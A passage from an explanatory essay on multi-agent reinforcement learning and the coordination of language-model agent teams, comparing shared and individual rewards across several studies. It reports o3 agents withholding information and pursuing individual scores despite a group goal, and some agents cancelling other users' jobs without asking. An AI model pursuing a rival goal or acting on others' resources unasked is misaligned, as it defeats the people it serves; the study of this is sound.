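Sharing rewards adds noise, but it can also draw agents towards useful work that earns nothing directly. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a world that has two places. Visiting the first earns nothing, but it makes a reward available at the second. An agent on its own may never learn to visit the first place because it gets no reward there. If it has a teammate at the second place, it gets a share of what the teammate collects, which encourages it to return to the first.

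As a team grows, the chance that some teammate is collecting a reward rises, but the shared reward also varies less. Radke and colleagues prove that the mean reward gives agents less information about their actions as the team gets larger, and that in the limit they can learn nothing from it. In a four-place version of their example, a single agent achieved 25% of the best possible reward and a team of two achieved 67%, while larger teams gained little more. In Clean Up, teams of two and four did best. In a team of four, the two cleaners divided the river between them, but in a team of six, two of the three cleaners worked on the same stretch.

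The Clean Up figures probably overstate the learning problem because the map stayed the same size as the team grew, so larger teams had to divide a limited supply of apples among more agents. The duplicated cleaning and the credo experiment, which kept the number of agents fixed, are better evidence of poor coordination.

Agents can also stop contributing altogether, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. This looks like free-riding, but an agent that leaves the cleaning to others in the original Clean Up game benefits from it, whereas under a fully shared reward it loses along with everyone else. An agent with a shared reward stays idle because rewards keep arriving while it does nothing, and the learning algorithm cannot reliably detect that more effort would increase them. An evaluator who sees an idle agent in a control version should therefore suspect poor learning before selfishness.

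Groups of language models trained on a shared reward have the same problem, in which one agent contributes almost nothing but gets equal credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this among five recurring failures. The training method can also contribute. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces laziness to how a common training method calculates its updates over several turns of conversation. Its remedy is to estimate how much each agent's contribution influenced the result.

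In an earlier large comparison, Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on the games in Melting Pot, then trained a "prosocial" version of each that received the group's mean reward. The prosocial agents scored lower overall, but in Clean Up they were the only ones that did clearly better than random.

These scores measure coordination loss poorly, because many of the tests paired the agents with strangers. Prosocial agents had trained only with other cooperators and were easy for defectors to exploit. In Melting Pot's versions of the meeting game and the stag hunt, two of the three prosocial algorithms did about as well as the originals in training but scored closer to random in the tests. For a matched pair, the training scores are more relevant, since they measure how agents perform with their training partners.

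Melting Pot also has games in which a control version would be uninformative. In its two cooking games, no algorithm did better than random even in training, with either kind of reward. The motive gap was therefore close to zero, but it doesn't measure how much conflict would matter to agents that could cook.

### Making a shared reward easier to learn from

Partial sharing is the simplest remedy, but it leaves some of the conflict, and the best amount of sharing depends on the game. Compared with common reward, half sharing nearly doubled the return in Clean Up but lowered it by 41% in Gift Refinement.

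Agents with a social value orientation, which pursue a target for how their own reward compares with the others' average, show a similar pattern. With the most altruistic target, they earned 1,411 in Clean Up, compared with 970 for common reward, but only 228 in Gift Refinement. They may have done well in Clean Up because their reward still includes what they earn themselves.

Experimenters can also use partial sharing as a temporary aid. OpenAI did this when it trained OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that played the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the amount of sharing "team spirit", written τ. Each agent received:

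(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's mean reward

OpenAI ultimately wanted agents to maximise the team's success, which means τ = 1. But a lower value early in training reduced the noise and helped agents learn to fight individually. A control version could likewise start training with partial sharing and finish with full sharing. The final agents would then have no conflict of interest, and their early training would have been less noisy.

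#### Difference rewards

A difference reward measures an agent's own contribution to the group's reward. The experimenter takes the group's reward and subtracts what the group would have received if this agent had acted differently or done nothing. In the example with right and wrong actions, suppose the comparison is always with the wrong action. An agent's difference reward is then 1/n if it chooses the right action and 0 if it chooses the wrong one, so its teammates' choices no longer add noise.

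With difference rewards, agents no longer receive equal payoffs, but their interests still don't conflict. The amount subtracted from the group's reward doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the group's reward. For the same reason, difference rewards don't remove bad equilibria. If the two hot-dog vendors are stuck in the wrong places, with a mean of $220 instead of $340, either vendor would still lower its difference reward by moving alone.

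The main practical difficulty is working out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. This is easy in the simple example, but in Clean Up the experimenter would have to simulate how many apples would have grown later if an agent had not cleaned a particular stretch of river.

#### Centralised critics

Other methods keep the reward fully shared and change how the algorithm learns from it. A critic is a network that predicts future reward, which lets the algorithm check whether an action did better than predicted. A centralised critic can use every agent's observations during training, although each agent still acts on its own observations. It can therefore predict some of the variation in reward that an independent learner would wrongly attribute to its own actions.

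Guo and colleagues tested multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which has a critic of this kind. It did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms but worse than independent learners with common reward in Gift Refinement and the Partnership version of Commons Harvest. They suggest that training was less stable because the critic had to process every agent's observations at once. A critic that only predicts how well the group will do from a given position does not show which agent was responsible for the result.

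A method called COMA addresses this with a counterfactual baseline. Its critic estimates the group's reward for the action an agent took, then subtracts the average over all the actions the agent might have taken, with its teammates' actions unchanged. Suppose two of an agent's four teammates have chosen correctly. The mean reward is 0.6 if the agent also chooses correctly and 0.4 if it doesn't. At first the agent chooses at random, so the baseline is 0.5 and the two actions score +0.1 and −0.1. These scores would be the same however many teammates had chosen correctly.

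*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021) proves that the extra noise from teammates can grow in proportion to the number of agents, and that a counterfactual baseline removes this growth. But the baseline is only as accurate as the critic's estimates, and the number of action combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

A similar idea has helped small language models. In an experiment in *COSAC* (2026), four models answered science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the reward depended on the whole team agreeing on the correct answer, models trained with separate credit for each agent finished with an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.84 for models trained without it. The error ranges for these two figures overlap slightly, but the models with separate credit also learned faster, and the error ranges for learning speed do not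 overlap. The benefit was less clear when the reward depended on how many individual answers were correct.

#### Value decomposition

In value decomposition, each agent estimates how good each of its actions is, and the algorithm combines these estimates into an estimate of the group's reward. The simplest version, VDN, adds them up. Training adjusts the individual estimates until their sum predicts the shared reward. Each agent can then pick the action with its highest estimate.

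A sum of the players' separate contributions can't represent the reward in every game. In the pooled prisoner's dilemma with a temptation payoff of 7, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 3.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. If the contributions added up, the rewards for the two outcomes in which the players choose the same action would have the same total as those for the two in which they choose differently. But the totals are 4 and 7. If an algorithm were trained on all four outcomes equally often, the average reward would be 3.25 after cooperating and 2.25 after defecting. Both players would then cooperate and get 3 each, when they could get 3.5 each if one of them defected.

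A more flexible version, QMIX, can combine the agents' estimates in any way, as long as raising one agent's estimate never lowers the group's. It can't represent this game correctly either, because whether a player should cooperate depends on what the other does. In SocialJax, VDN did better than training on individual reward in several games but did poorly in harder ones such as Clean Up.

#### Using the individual rewards

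When a control version is made from a mixed-motive game, each agent's individual reward is already available, unlike in many team tasks. The agents can't recover these rewards from the total. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) describes a method that uses the individual rewards while still training agents to maximise the total. It estimates which agents affect one another. The method relies on each agent being able to tell from its own observations which others it affects or is affected by, which often isn't possible. It may also fail in games where events depend more on the agents' positions than on their actions.

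### When the agents share a network

Many experiments use one neural network for all the agents. Each agent still acts on its own observations, but every update applies to all of them. This makes coordination easier because when one agent learns a convention, the others learn it at the same moment, and no agent has to adapt to a partner that is learning something different.

Agents that share a network can do surprisingly well without any of the remedies above. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites experiments in the video game StarCraft where independent PPO agents that shared a network and received only a team reward performed as well as value decomposition and counterfactual methods. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained this way learned to divide up the work. *Avalon-M1* applies the same approach to language models, training every agent on one collective reward without estimating individual contributions.

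However, a shared network can be a disadvantage when agents have to take different roles. Two copies of a policy that see the same thing must choose each action with the same probability. In the two-car game, this would limit them to a mean of 3.2, although they would get 4 if one took the motorway and the other the beach road. The problem is smaller in a grid world, where agents in different positions see different things and so can act differently.

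The main SocialJax results come from agents that share one network. Guo and colleagues repeated the training with a separate network for each agent, under both individual and common reward, and the agents learned at essentially the same rate. Sharing a network therefore probably doesn't explain the size of the motive gap in these games. But separate networks that train together for hundreds of millions of steps can still develop conventions that work only among themselves, so neither version shows how well the agents would coordinate with partners they hadn't trained with.

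## Do language-model agents work together when told to pursue one goal?

Unlike the learning agents, language-model agents are usually only told their goal in a prompt, so they may not pursue it. Yadav and colleagues tested how effective stating a goal is, using the information-sharing task in which agents lose nothing by helping.

### The experiment

Ten copies of one model play colleagues at a company for 20 rounds. They start with different shares of 100 pieces of information, such as budgets and sales figures. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. Submitting a completed task earns the agent $10,000 and brings a new task. A public directory lists who holds what. During its turn, an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes, and it keeps a copy of anything it sends.

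The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the group's revenue, but it also contains a revenue board that lists every agent's individual earnings.

Perfect play is simple. Each agent requests every missing piece of information from everyone who holds it, answers every request truthfully, and submits each task as soon as it is ready. Pieces requested in one round are usable in the next, so a task takes two rounds. Ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in total. A program that followed this rule averaged 204, because agents accumulate information, so some later tasks go faster.

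Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each, then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece, and the agents only had to answer requests and submit tasks. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only had to make requests and submit tasks. The first three numeric columns show completed tasks as a share of perfect play. The last two describe the baseline runs.

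| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | 52% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | 66% | 68% |
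| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% | 11% |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeds 100% because the count of answers includes information that nobody had requested.)

Yadav and colleagues argue that if a model does badly when software makes the requests, its agents must be failing to share, and that if it does badly when software answers the requests, they must be failing to ask or to submit. By this test, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini lack cooperation, since all three score below 20% when software makes the requests and above 90% when software answers them. By the same test, Gemini 2.5 Flash fails to ask or to submit, and GPT-4.1-mini has both problems.

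They also conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the weaker o3-mini scored three times as high as o3. Across the eight models, the correlation between baseline score and a public ranking of general ability was only 0.16. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong positive or negative correlation remains possible.

### Does the automation isolate a motive?

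If automating requests only saved the agents some work, no model should do worse than in the baseline. Five of the eight did better, but o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%. (The small fall for o3 is within the error range.)

Unwillingness to share is a poor explanation for o3-mini's results. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the baseline and still answered 77% when requests were automated. But with automated requests, they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95%. An agent that doesn't submit a ready task loses $10,000 for itself as well as for the group, so a selfish agent would have submitted it.

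GPT-5-mini's results are also hard to explain by withholding. When requests were automated, its agents answered 65% of them, up from 45%, but submitted a smaller share of their ready tasks and finished half as many tasks as before.

The automation probably changed the task. The software repeats its requests for missing pieces every round, so messages pile up for slow agents. Agents may also lose track of tasks when they no longer plan the requests themselves. Or the automation may have changed their motives, by making them less willing to respond to a stream of automatic requests than to a colleague who asks and offers something in return.

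The case that agents withheld information is stronger for o3. Its agents answered about 60% of requests whether or not requests were automated. Yadav and colleagues also searched 8,807 of the private notes that agents wrote each round for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting their own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In the runs that o3-mini's notes came from, its agents completed only 27 tasks on average, so they could do very badly while almost never writing about withholding.

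Even o3's notes don't clearly show an agent refusing to help when helping would lose it nothing. One agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders keep the information they send, so this agent seems to have misunderstood the rules. The prompt printed in the paper tells agents to "transfer" information and never states that the sender keeps a copy. Agents could have worked this out from their own lists, but one that didn't would have thought it lost whatever it sent.

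Withholding also can't account for all of o3's losses. Its agents answered a larger share of requests than those of GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-R1, but finished fewer than half as many tasks. The biggest difference was that o3 submitted only 45% of its ready tasks. When software handled the replies, o3 submitted every ready task. Yadav and colleagues take this as proof of competence, but agents in that condition also had much less to keep track of.

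### Protocols, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original task:

- **Explicit protocol:** the prompt told agents to request everything they needed, send information when asked and submit tasks as soon as possible.
- **Sharing bonus:** agents earned $1,000 for each piece they truthfully sent.
- **Hidden scores:** agents no longer saw the revenue board, public system messages or their own earlier notes.

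The table again shows completed tasks as a share of perfect play.

| Model | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
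| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, while the protocol raised it by 83%. Both draw attention to sharing, but only the bonus rewards it, so the difference is good evidence that o3's agents responded to their individual scores despite being told to maximise the group's score. Even with the bonus, o3 produced about half of what perfect play would.

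For the other models, the interventions that helped most match the diagnosed problems less closely. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, although the automation test had classed it as uncooperative. Yadav and colleagues, however, describe it as limited by competence when they explain why the protocol helped. GPT-4.1-mini, which struggled with both sides of the exchange, gained most when scores were hidden.

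Hiding the scores may have made agents less competitive, as Yadav and colleagues suggest. But it also shortened the prompt and removed the agents' notes, and either change could have affected a model that was losing track of its work. Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks with scores hidden, perhaps because it had used the public information to coordinate, though the error ranges overlap.

More time didn't solve the problem for o3, which completed 80 of a possible 314 tasks (25%) in 30 rounds. All eight models date from 2025, so these scores may not describe current models.

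### A stated goal and the goal an agent pursues

The instruction to maximise group revenue competed with the individual figures on the revenue board and with whatever the models had learned about how colleagues in a company behave. In their private notes, the o3 agents used market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" about 27 times per 1,000 words, although the task has no market.

Stating a shared goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a model pursues it. Language-model agents that fail in a control version may be unable to do their own parts of the task, unable to fit the parts together, or pursuing something else. An experimenter who attributes the whole failure to incompetence would mistake o3's bargaining for a lack of coordination skill. Conversely, someone who saw only o3-mini's 17% with requests automated might wrongly conclude that it refused to share.

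An experimenter can look for a motive by rewarding agents for helping, as Yadav and colleagues did, and by checking whether agents also neglect steps that would benefit themselves. Rewording the goal can also help, since a result that depends on one phrase is weak evidence about the model. Removing the individual scores keeps a rival goal out of the prompt. The tasks below have no such scores.

### One coding agent or two

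*CooperBench* compares two coding agents, each writing one feature, with a single agent that writes both. The two agents work on separate copies of the same open-source program and can message each other. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. The benchmark has 652 pairs of features, chosen so that the changes are compatible but likely to overlap.

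| Model | Pairs completed by one agent | Pairs completed by two agents | Two agents as a share of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 73% |

Overall, the two-agent teams completed 54% as many pairs as the single agents did. Adding more agents seems to lower success further. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

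A single agent has an advantage because it sees both feature descriptions, while each member of a team sees only its own. But teams can overcome this. The later conference version of *CooperBench* reports that pairs of human developers completed nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents completed three out of ten. The best models also failed about half the time on pairs of features that they could build individually, so programming difficulty can't explain those failures.

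Exchanging messages did little to help the agents succeed. GPT-5 teams succeeded 27.9% of the time whether or not they could communicate. Messages reduced overlapping edits, but software could resolve many of those clashes anyway. In one failure, two agents had to add different options to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. One agent then reported the wrong default setting for the other's option, and neither noticed.

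The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent explained its plans clearly but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment, for example by announcing a change that was missing from its code. In the other 26%, communication broke down, for example when an agent didn't answer a question.

These failures look like poor coordination, but the prompt leaves some doubt about the agents' goal. It tells each agent to implement its own feature and avoid merge conflicts, without stating that the two succeed or fail together. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which one agent warns its partner that adding a certain section of code will cause a clash, and the partner replies that it will add the complete section. The partner may have cared only about finishing its own feature, or thought that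 putting everything in one place would prevent the clash.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) describes a design in which one condition gives each agent its partner's requirement word for word and an instruction to solve both problems together. Comparing this condition with ordinary messaging would show how much of the loss comes from missing information and an unclear common goal.

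A newer model had the same difficulty in the standard set-up. In *Relic* (2026), a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 of 47 pairs of features, while two agents completed 13. Two agents using Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, completed 28. The loss therefore depends on how the team works as well as on the model. However, the single agent did not use Relic, so the result doesn't show that two agents are better than one with the same support.

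Task difficulty also matters. *CooperBench* found the largest gap on tasks of medium difficulty. *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles, reports that teams help when single agents struggle and hurt when single agents already do well. Measuring the coordination loss on only one kind of task could easily mislead an experimenter about a model's coordination skill.

### Dividing the information and then the agents

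Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separated the effect of divided information from the effect of having two agents. They tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, on mazes of six by six squares. Each model worked under three conditions:

- One agent saw the full map.
- One agent saw two copies of the map, each with about half of the squares hidden. Together the copies showed the whole maze.
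- Two agents running on the same model saw one incomplete copy each and had to agree on every move.

The score was the share of the route to the goal that the agents completed. Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when one agent had to combine two incomplete maps, but almost all did worse when two agents had to combine the same information through conversation. The drop in score from one agent combining the maps to two agents doing so directly measures coordination loss.

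The two agents had to reach the goal together, so neither could gain by withholding its half of the map. Even so, they often struggled to establish a common language. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave each position as (row, column), and the second read it as (column, row). The start and the goal, at (1, 1) and (5, 5), are the same in either order, so the agents couldn't detect the mistake from those positions.

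Larger models and those trained to reason at length tended to do better in pairs, with some exceptions. The losses were especially large for small models trained to imitate bigger ones. Sun and colleagues' divided puzzles gave a similar result. Capability therefore seems to help when agents have to understand each other, but the o3 results suggest it may not help when they have to choose to share.

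Davidson and colleagues also found that much of the gap closed when a stronger model started the conversation and then handed over to a weaker one. This suggests that the weaker models could often follow a shared way of describing the maze but had trouble setting one up.

### Coordinating with a stranger

Agents that run on different models can't assume that their partners share their habits. In what researchers call zero-shot coordination, agents developed separately must work together at their first meeting, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. In an early study, *LLM-Coordination* (2023), agents running on GPT-4-turbo coordinated well with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, although each agent played only three games and relied on software built for the purpose.

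In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used simpler games and general-purpose software. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Both players receive 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, but the players haven't agreed what the light means. She can also remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5 but guarantees a net reward of 5.

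Suppose that Bob guesses, and that p is the probability that he interprets the light as Alice intended. Signalling then gives an average reward of:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4. With a stranger, p is about 1/2 and the average is 0, so Alice should remove the wall.

Hayler and colleagues explained this kind of test to the models and told them to maximise their score with unfamiliar partners, but many still signalled. Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 took a light that was on to mean a dog, and each treated its own choice as natural. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall instead.

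The agents also misjudged partners identical to themselves. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time at first, but only about 5% when told its partner was another copy of itself. Relying on the light would have made sense if the copies had a consistent code. But GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not use it to tell them apart.

Because the agents shared a single reward, selfishness is unlikely to explain their failures. They seem to have been trying to avoid the penalty for removing the wall, and to have overestimated how predictable they were. General advice against arbitrary conventions reduced failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2, but it made agents too cautious in games where they needed to develop a convention as they played.

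Newer models had mixed results in the cat-and-dog game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) found much better coordination when newer models could test their ideas. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 up to two hours to write a program to play a cooperative game. The models could test their programs only with partners they had written themselves. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs.

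In one kitchen from Overcooked V2, a version of the cooking game designed to test coordination with strangers, conventional reinforcement-learning agents scored 172 with their training partners and 36 with strangers. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196. Programs written by different models also worked well together. But in a kitchen where partners had to form a convention during play, programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with their own partners and 120 with strangers.

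In Hanabi, specialised learning agents still scored up to 24.4 points out of 25 when paired with separately trained agents of the same type, compared with 19.5 for programs written by Claude Fable 5.1. But Fable's programs adapted better to a bot that follows human conventions, scoring 14.9 with it, compared with 5.6 for the best specialised agent. Their score with the bot was 20.3 when the model had read a description of the conventions.

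The improvement over Hayler and colleagues' results probably has several causes. The models were newer, and they could revise their programs, whereas the earlier ones had to write theirs in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that revision was essential for consistently good results. Weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also did worse under the new procedure. Familiarity with the games may have helped, though GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six original kitchens, and the models also did well in two new ones.

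Chirra and colleagues also tested whether the stated goal mattered by asking the same models to write programs that would score as highly as possible either with their own partners or with strangers. For the first goal, the researchers kept the program that scored highest with its own partners. For the second, the model chose which program to keep. The more capable models wrote programs that worked better with strangers when that was the goal. When the goal was to do well with their own partners, those models wrote more specialised programs, which scored higher with their partners but lost more with strangers.

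The stated goal therefore seems to have affected the programs these models wrote, although the two ways of choosing the final programs may explain part of the difference. Each model wrote its program alone, with no colleagues asking for help and no individual score to protect, so the experiment couldn't have shown the kind of bargaining seen in o3.

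## How much worse do language-model agents do when their interests differ?

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) uses two matched versions of a negotiation game to compare language-model agents with and without a conflict of interest. The agents' scores suggest that the conflict mattered surprisingly little.

### One negotiation under three objectives

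In the game, two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can get at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each submits a list of the items they want. If the two lists don't fit together, both players get nothing.

Suppose a division of the items is worth X points to the first player and Y to the second. Liao and colleagues rewarded the first player with X + λY and the second with Y + λX. Setting λ = 0 gives the original mixed-motive game. If λ = 1, both players receive X + Y, which is the control version. If λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the players' average score is always zero. The control version isn't trivial, because each player still has to find out how much the other values the items.

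The shared reward counts both players' points, so we halve it before comparing the two versions. The best possible average is then 7.5 points per player in both.

| Players | Original game | Shared reward, halved | Motive gap | Gap as a share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Two copies of GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | about 0 |
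| Two copies of GPT-3.5, trained | 5.8 | 6.05 | 0.25 | 15% |

GPT-4 lost almost as many points with a shared reward as without one. Its run was small, so the true gap could be zero or somewhat larger than 0.1. Ordinary hard bargaining doesn't explain its low score either, because negotiators who always reached some efficient division, one where neither could get more without the other getting less, would average about 6.6 points.

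The untrained GPT-3.5 scores provide almost no evidence about motives, because the two copies agreed in only 6.8% of games in both versions. The model also made errors, such as submitting invalid proposals, in 56% of the control games, compared with 14% of the original games. Changing the objective therefore also changed how well the model could follow the rules.

Liao and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 separately for each objective. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and learned from the conversations that scored above average. The models trained on the original game agreed in 96% of games, compared with 91% for the shared-reward models, but only 46% of their games ended in an efficient division, compared with 90%. Their conversations also got shorter during training, while those of the shared-reward models got longer. The motive gap was only 0.25 points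 despite this large difference in behaviour, because the shared-reward models made better deals but slightly more often failed to reach one.

The gap was larger when the partner was a person. Untrained GPT-3.5 scored 0.8 in the original game and 2.3 per player under the shared reward, while the trained models scored 4.9 and 5.8, respectively. This comparison is rougher because the score in the original game seems to count only the model's own points. Liao and colleagues observed that people helped the weak model past its mistakes when they shared its reward, for example by suggesting what to propose, and had less reason to do so otherwise.

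### Separate agents for separate users

The losses are much larger in *Worse Together*, which has more agents and more realistic tasks. Paliskara and colleagues tested up to five models on 77 scenarios in four environments:

- **API key:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that can't cover all their jobs. The score is the value of the completed jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four users each want a software fix in the next release, but there isn't time to test all four. The score is the value of the fixes that get in.
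- **Clinic:** urgent patients need same-day appointments in a full calendar. A booking succeeds if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the patient who lost it gets a new one.
- **Personal assistant:** 4 to 16 users share a food order or a booking. One user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the group succeeds if the final order honours it.

The table compares two setups: one coordinator serving every user, and a team of agents, one per user, that can message one another. Scores are percentages of the best possible value for the first two environments and success rates for the others.

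| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Personal assistant | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Other models had similar trouble. In the clinic with scattered facts, GPT-5.6-sol scored 93% as a coordinator but 57% as a team. Silent teams, which had no message channel, reached only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) in the API key environment. But in the clinic, where agents could still read shared patient notes, silent teams did at least as well as messaging teams for four of the five models. With Opus 5, silent teams scored 81% and messaging teams scored 70%.

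Because none of these teams had a shared goal, the scores give W_one and W_mixed but not W_shared. In the API key environment, the Opus 5 team scored 70 points below the optimum. The coordinator scored 36 below it, so coordination loss and the motive gap together account for the other 34 points. If a team with a common goal scored 60, the coordination loss would be 4 points and the motive gap 30, and the users would mainly need a rule for settling competing claims. If it scored 35, the coordination loss would be 29 points and the motive gap 5, and better ways of working together would help more.

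The coordinator is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Its instructions ended "Do your best for everyone", which is not the same as maximising the total value of the jobs. Teams for four and eight users outscored the coordinator when they had a lead agent told to rank jobs strictly by value. Some of the apparent controller loss may therefore come from different interpretations of the goal.

### What the agents' behaviour suggests

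In the personal assistant environment, many failures look like poor coordination. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order, agents sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47–67%. An agent devoted to the whole group could just as easily order before seeing the request. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% in reruns without the block, and the Sonnet 5 teams in 62%, compared with 30%.

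Conflicting motives probably don't explain the clinic failures either, because all the agents followed one clinic procedure, which gives appointments to the patients who need them most. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 teams missed a patient whose facts had arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all the facts when it took its last action. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents not to pass urgent patients on, to act on what they heard about other patients, and to book before ending a call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. These new success rates are higher than the coordinators', but the coordinators didn't receive the same instructions.

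The API key environment is harder to interpret. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. The inactive agents may have been waiting for someone else to set priorities. Their inaction could also reflect loyalty to their own users, because the jobs started automatically and an agent that did nothing left its user's jobs running and using up the budget.

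Some agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents about 0.6 times and Opus 5 agents never. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The interference may not reflect conflicting motives, since an agent that wanted the highest total value would also cancel unimportant jobs, whoever owned them.

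### A partial common goal

In one merge-queue experiment, Paliskara and colleagues came close to setting a common goal for a team. They gave each of the four agents a written charter saying that together they were covering one release, and that what counted was the most valuable set of fixes. The table shows the share of the best possible value the agents achieved in each of the three scenarios.

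| Model and scenario | Ordinary team | Team with charter | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, one test machine | 65 | 81 | 79 |
| Opus 5, two machines, first set of test times | 89 | 86 | 98 |
| Opus 5, two machines, second set of test times | 91 | 86 | 100 |
| Sonnet 5, one test machine | 55 | 58 | 79 |
| Sonnet 5, two machines, first set of test times | 89 | 92 | 99 |
| Sonnet 5, two machines, second set of test times | 89 | 89 | 100 |

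The charter closed, on average, about a quarter of the gap to the coordinator for Opus 5 and an eighth for Sonnet 5. If we treat the charter team as W_shared, most of the loss is coordination loss. But the charter also contained practical advice, such as agreeing on an order within fifteen minutes and giving up the test machine when a fix couldn't finish in time. Some of the improvement could come from this advice, in which case the motive gap would be even smaller.

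On the other hand, the ordinary agents already had notes telling them to get the highest-value set of fixes into the release, so they weren't purely loyal to their own users. A comparison with agents that pursued only their own users' fixes might show a larger gap. The charter agents' users also still asked for their own fixes, so some of the conflict remained.

Adding one more rule raised the Opus 5 charter team's scores to 100%, 96% and 92%, an average above the coordinator's. The rule defined a fix's value as the harm its user had described divided by the testing time still needed. It also instructed agents not to argue for moving their own user's fix down the order because of technical details in the code. If agents needed that instruction, some of them may have been too ready to give way rather than too loyal to their users. Sonnet 5's average rose much less, from 80% to 85%.

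### Changing only the agents' role

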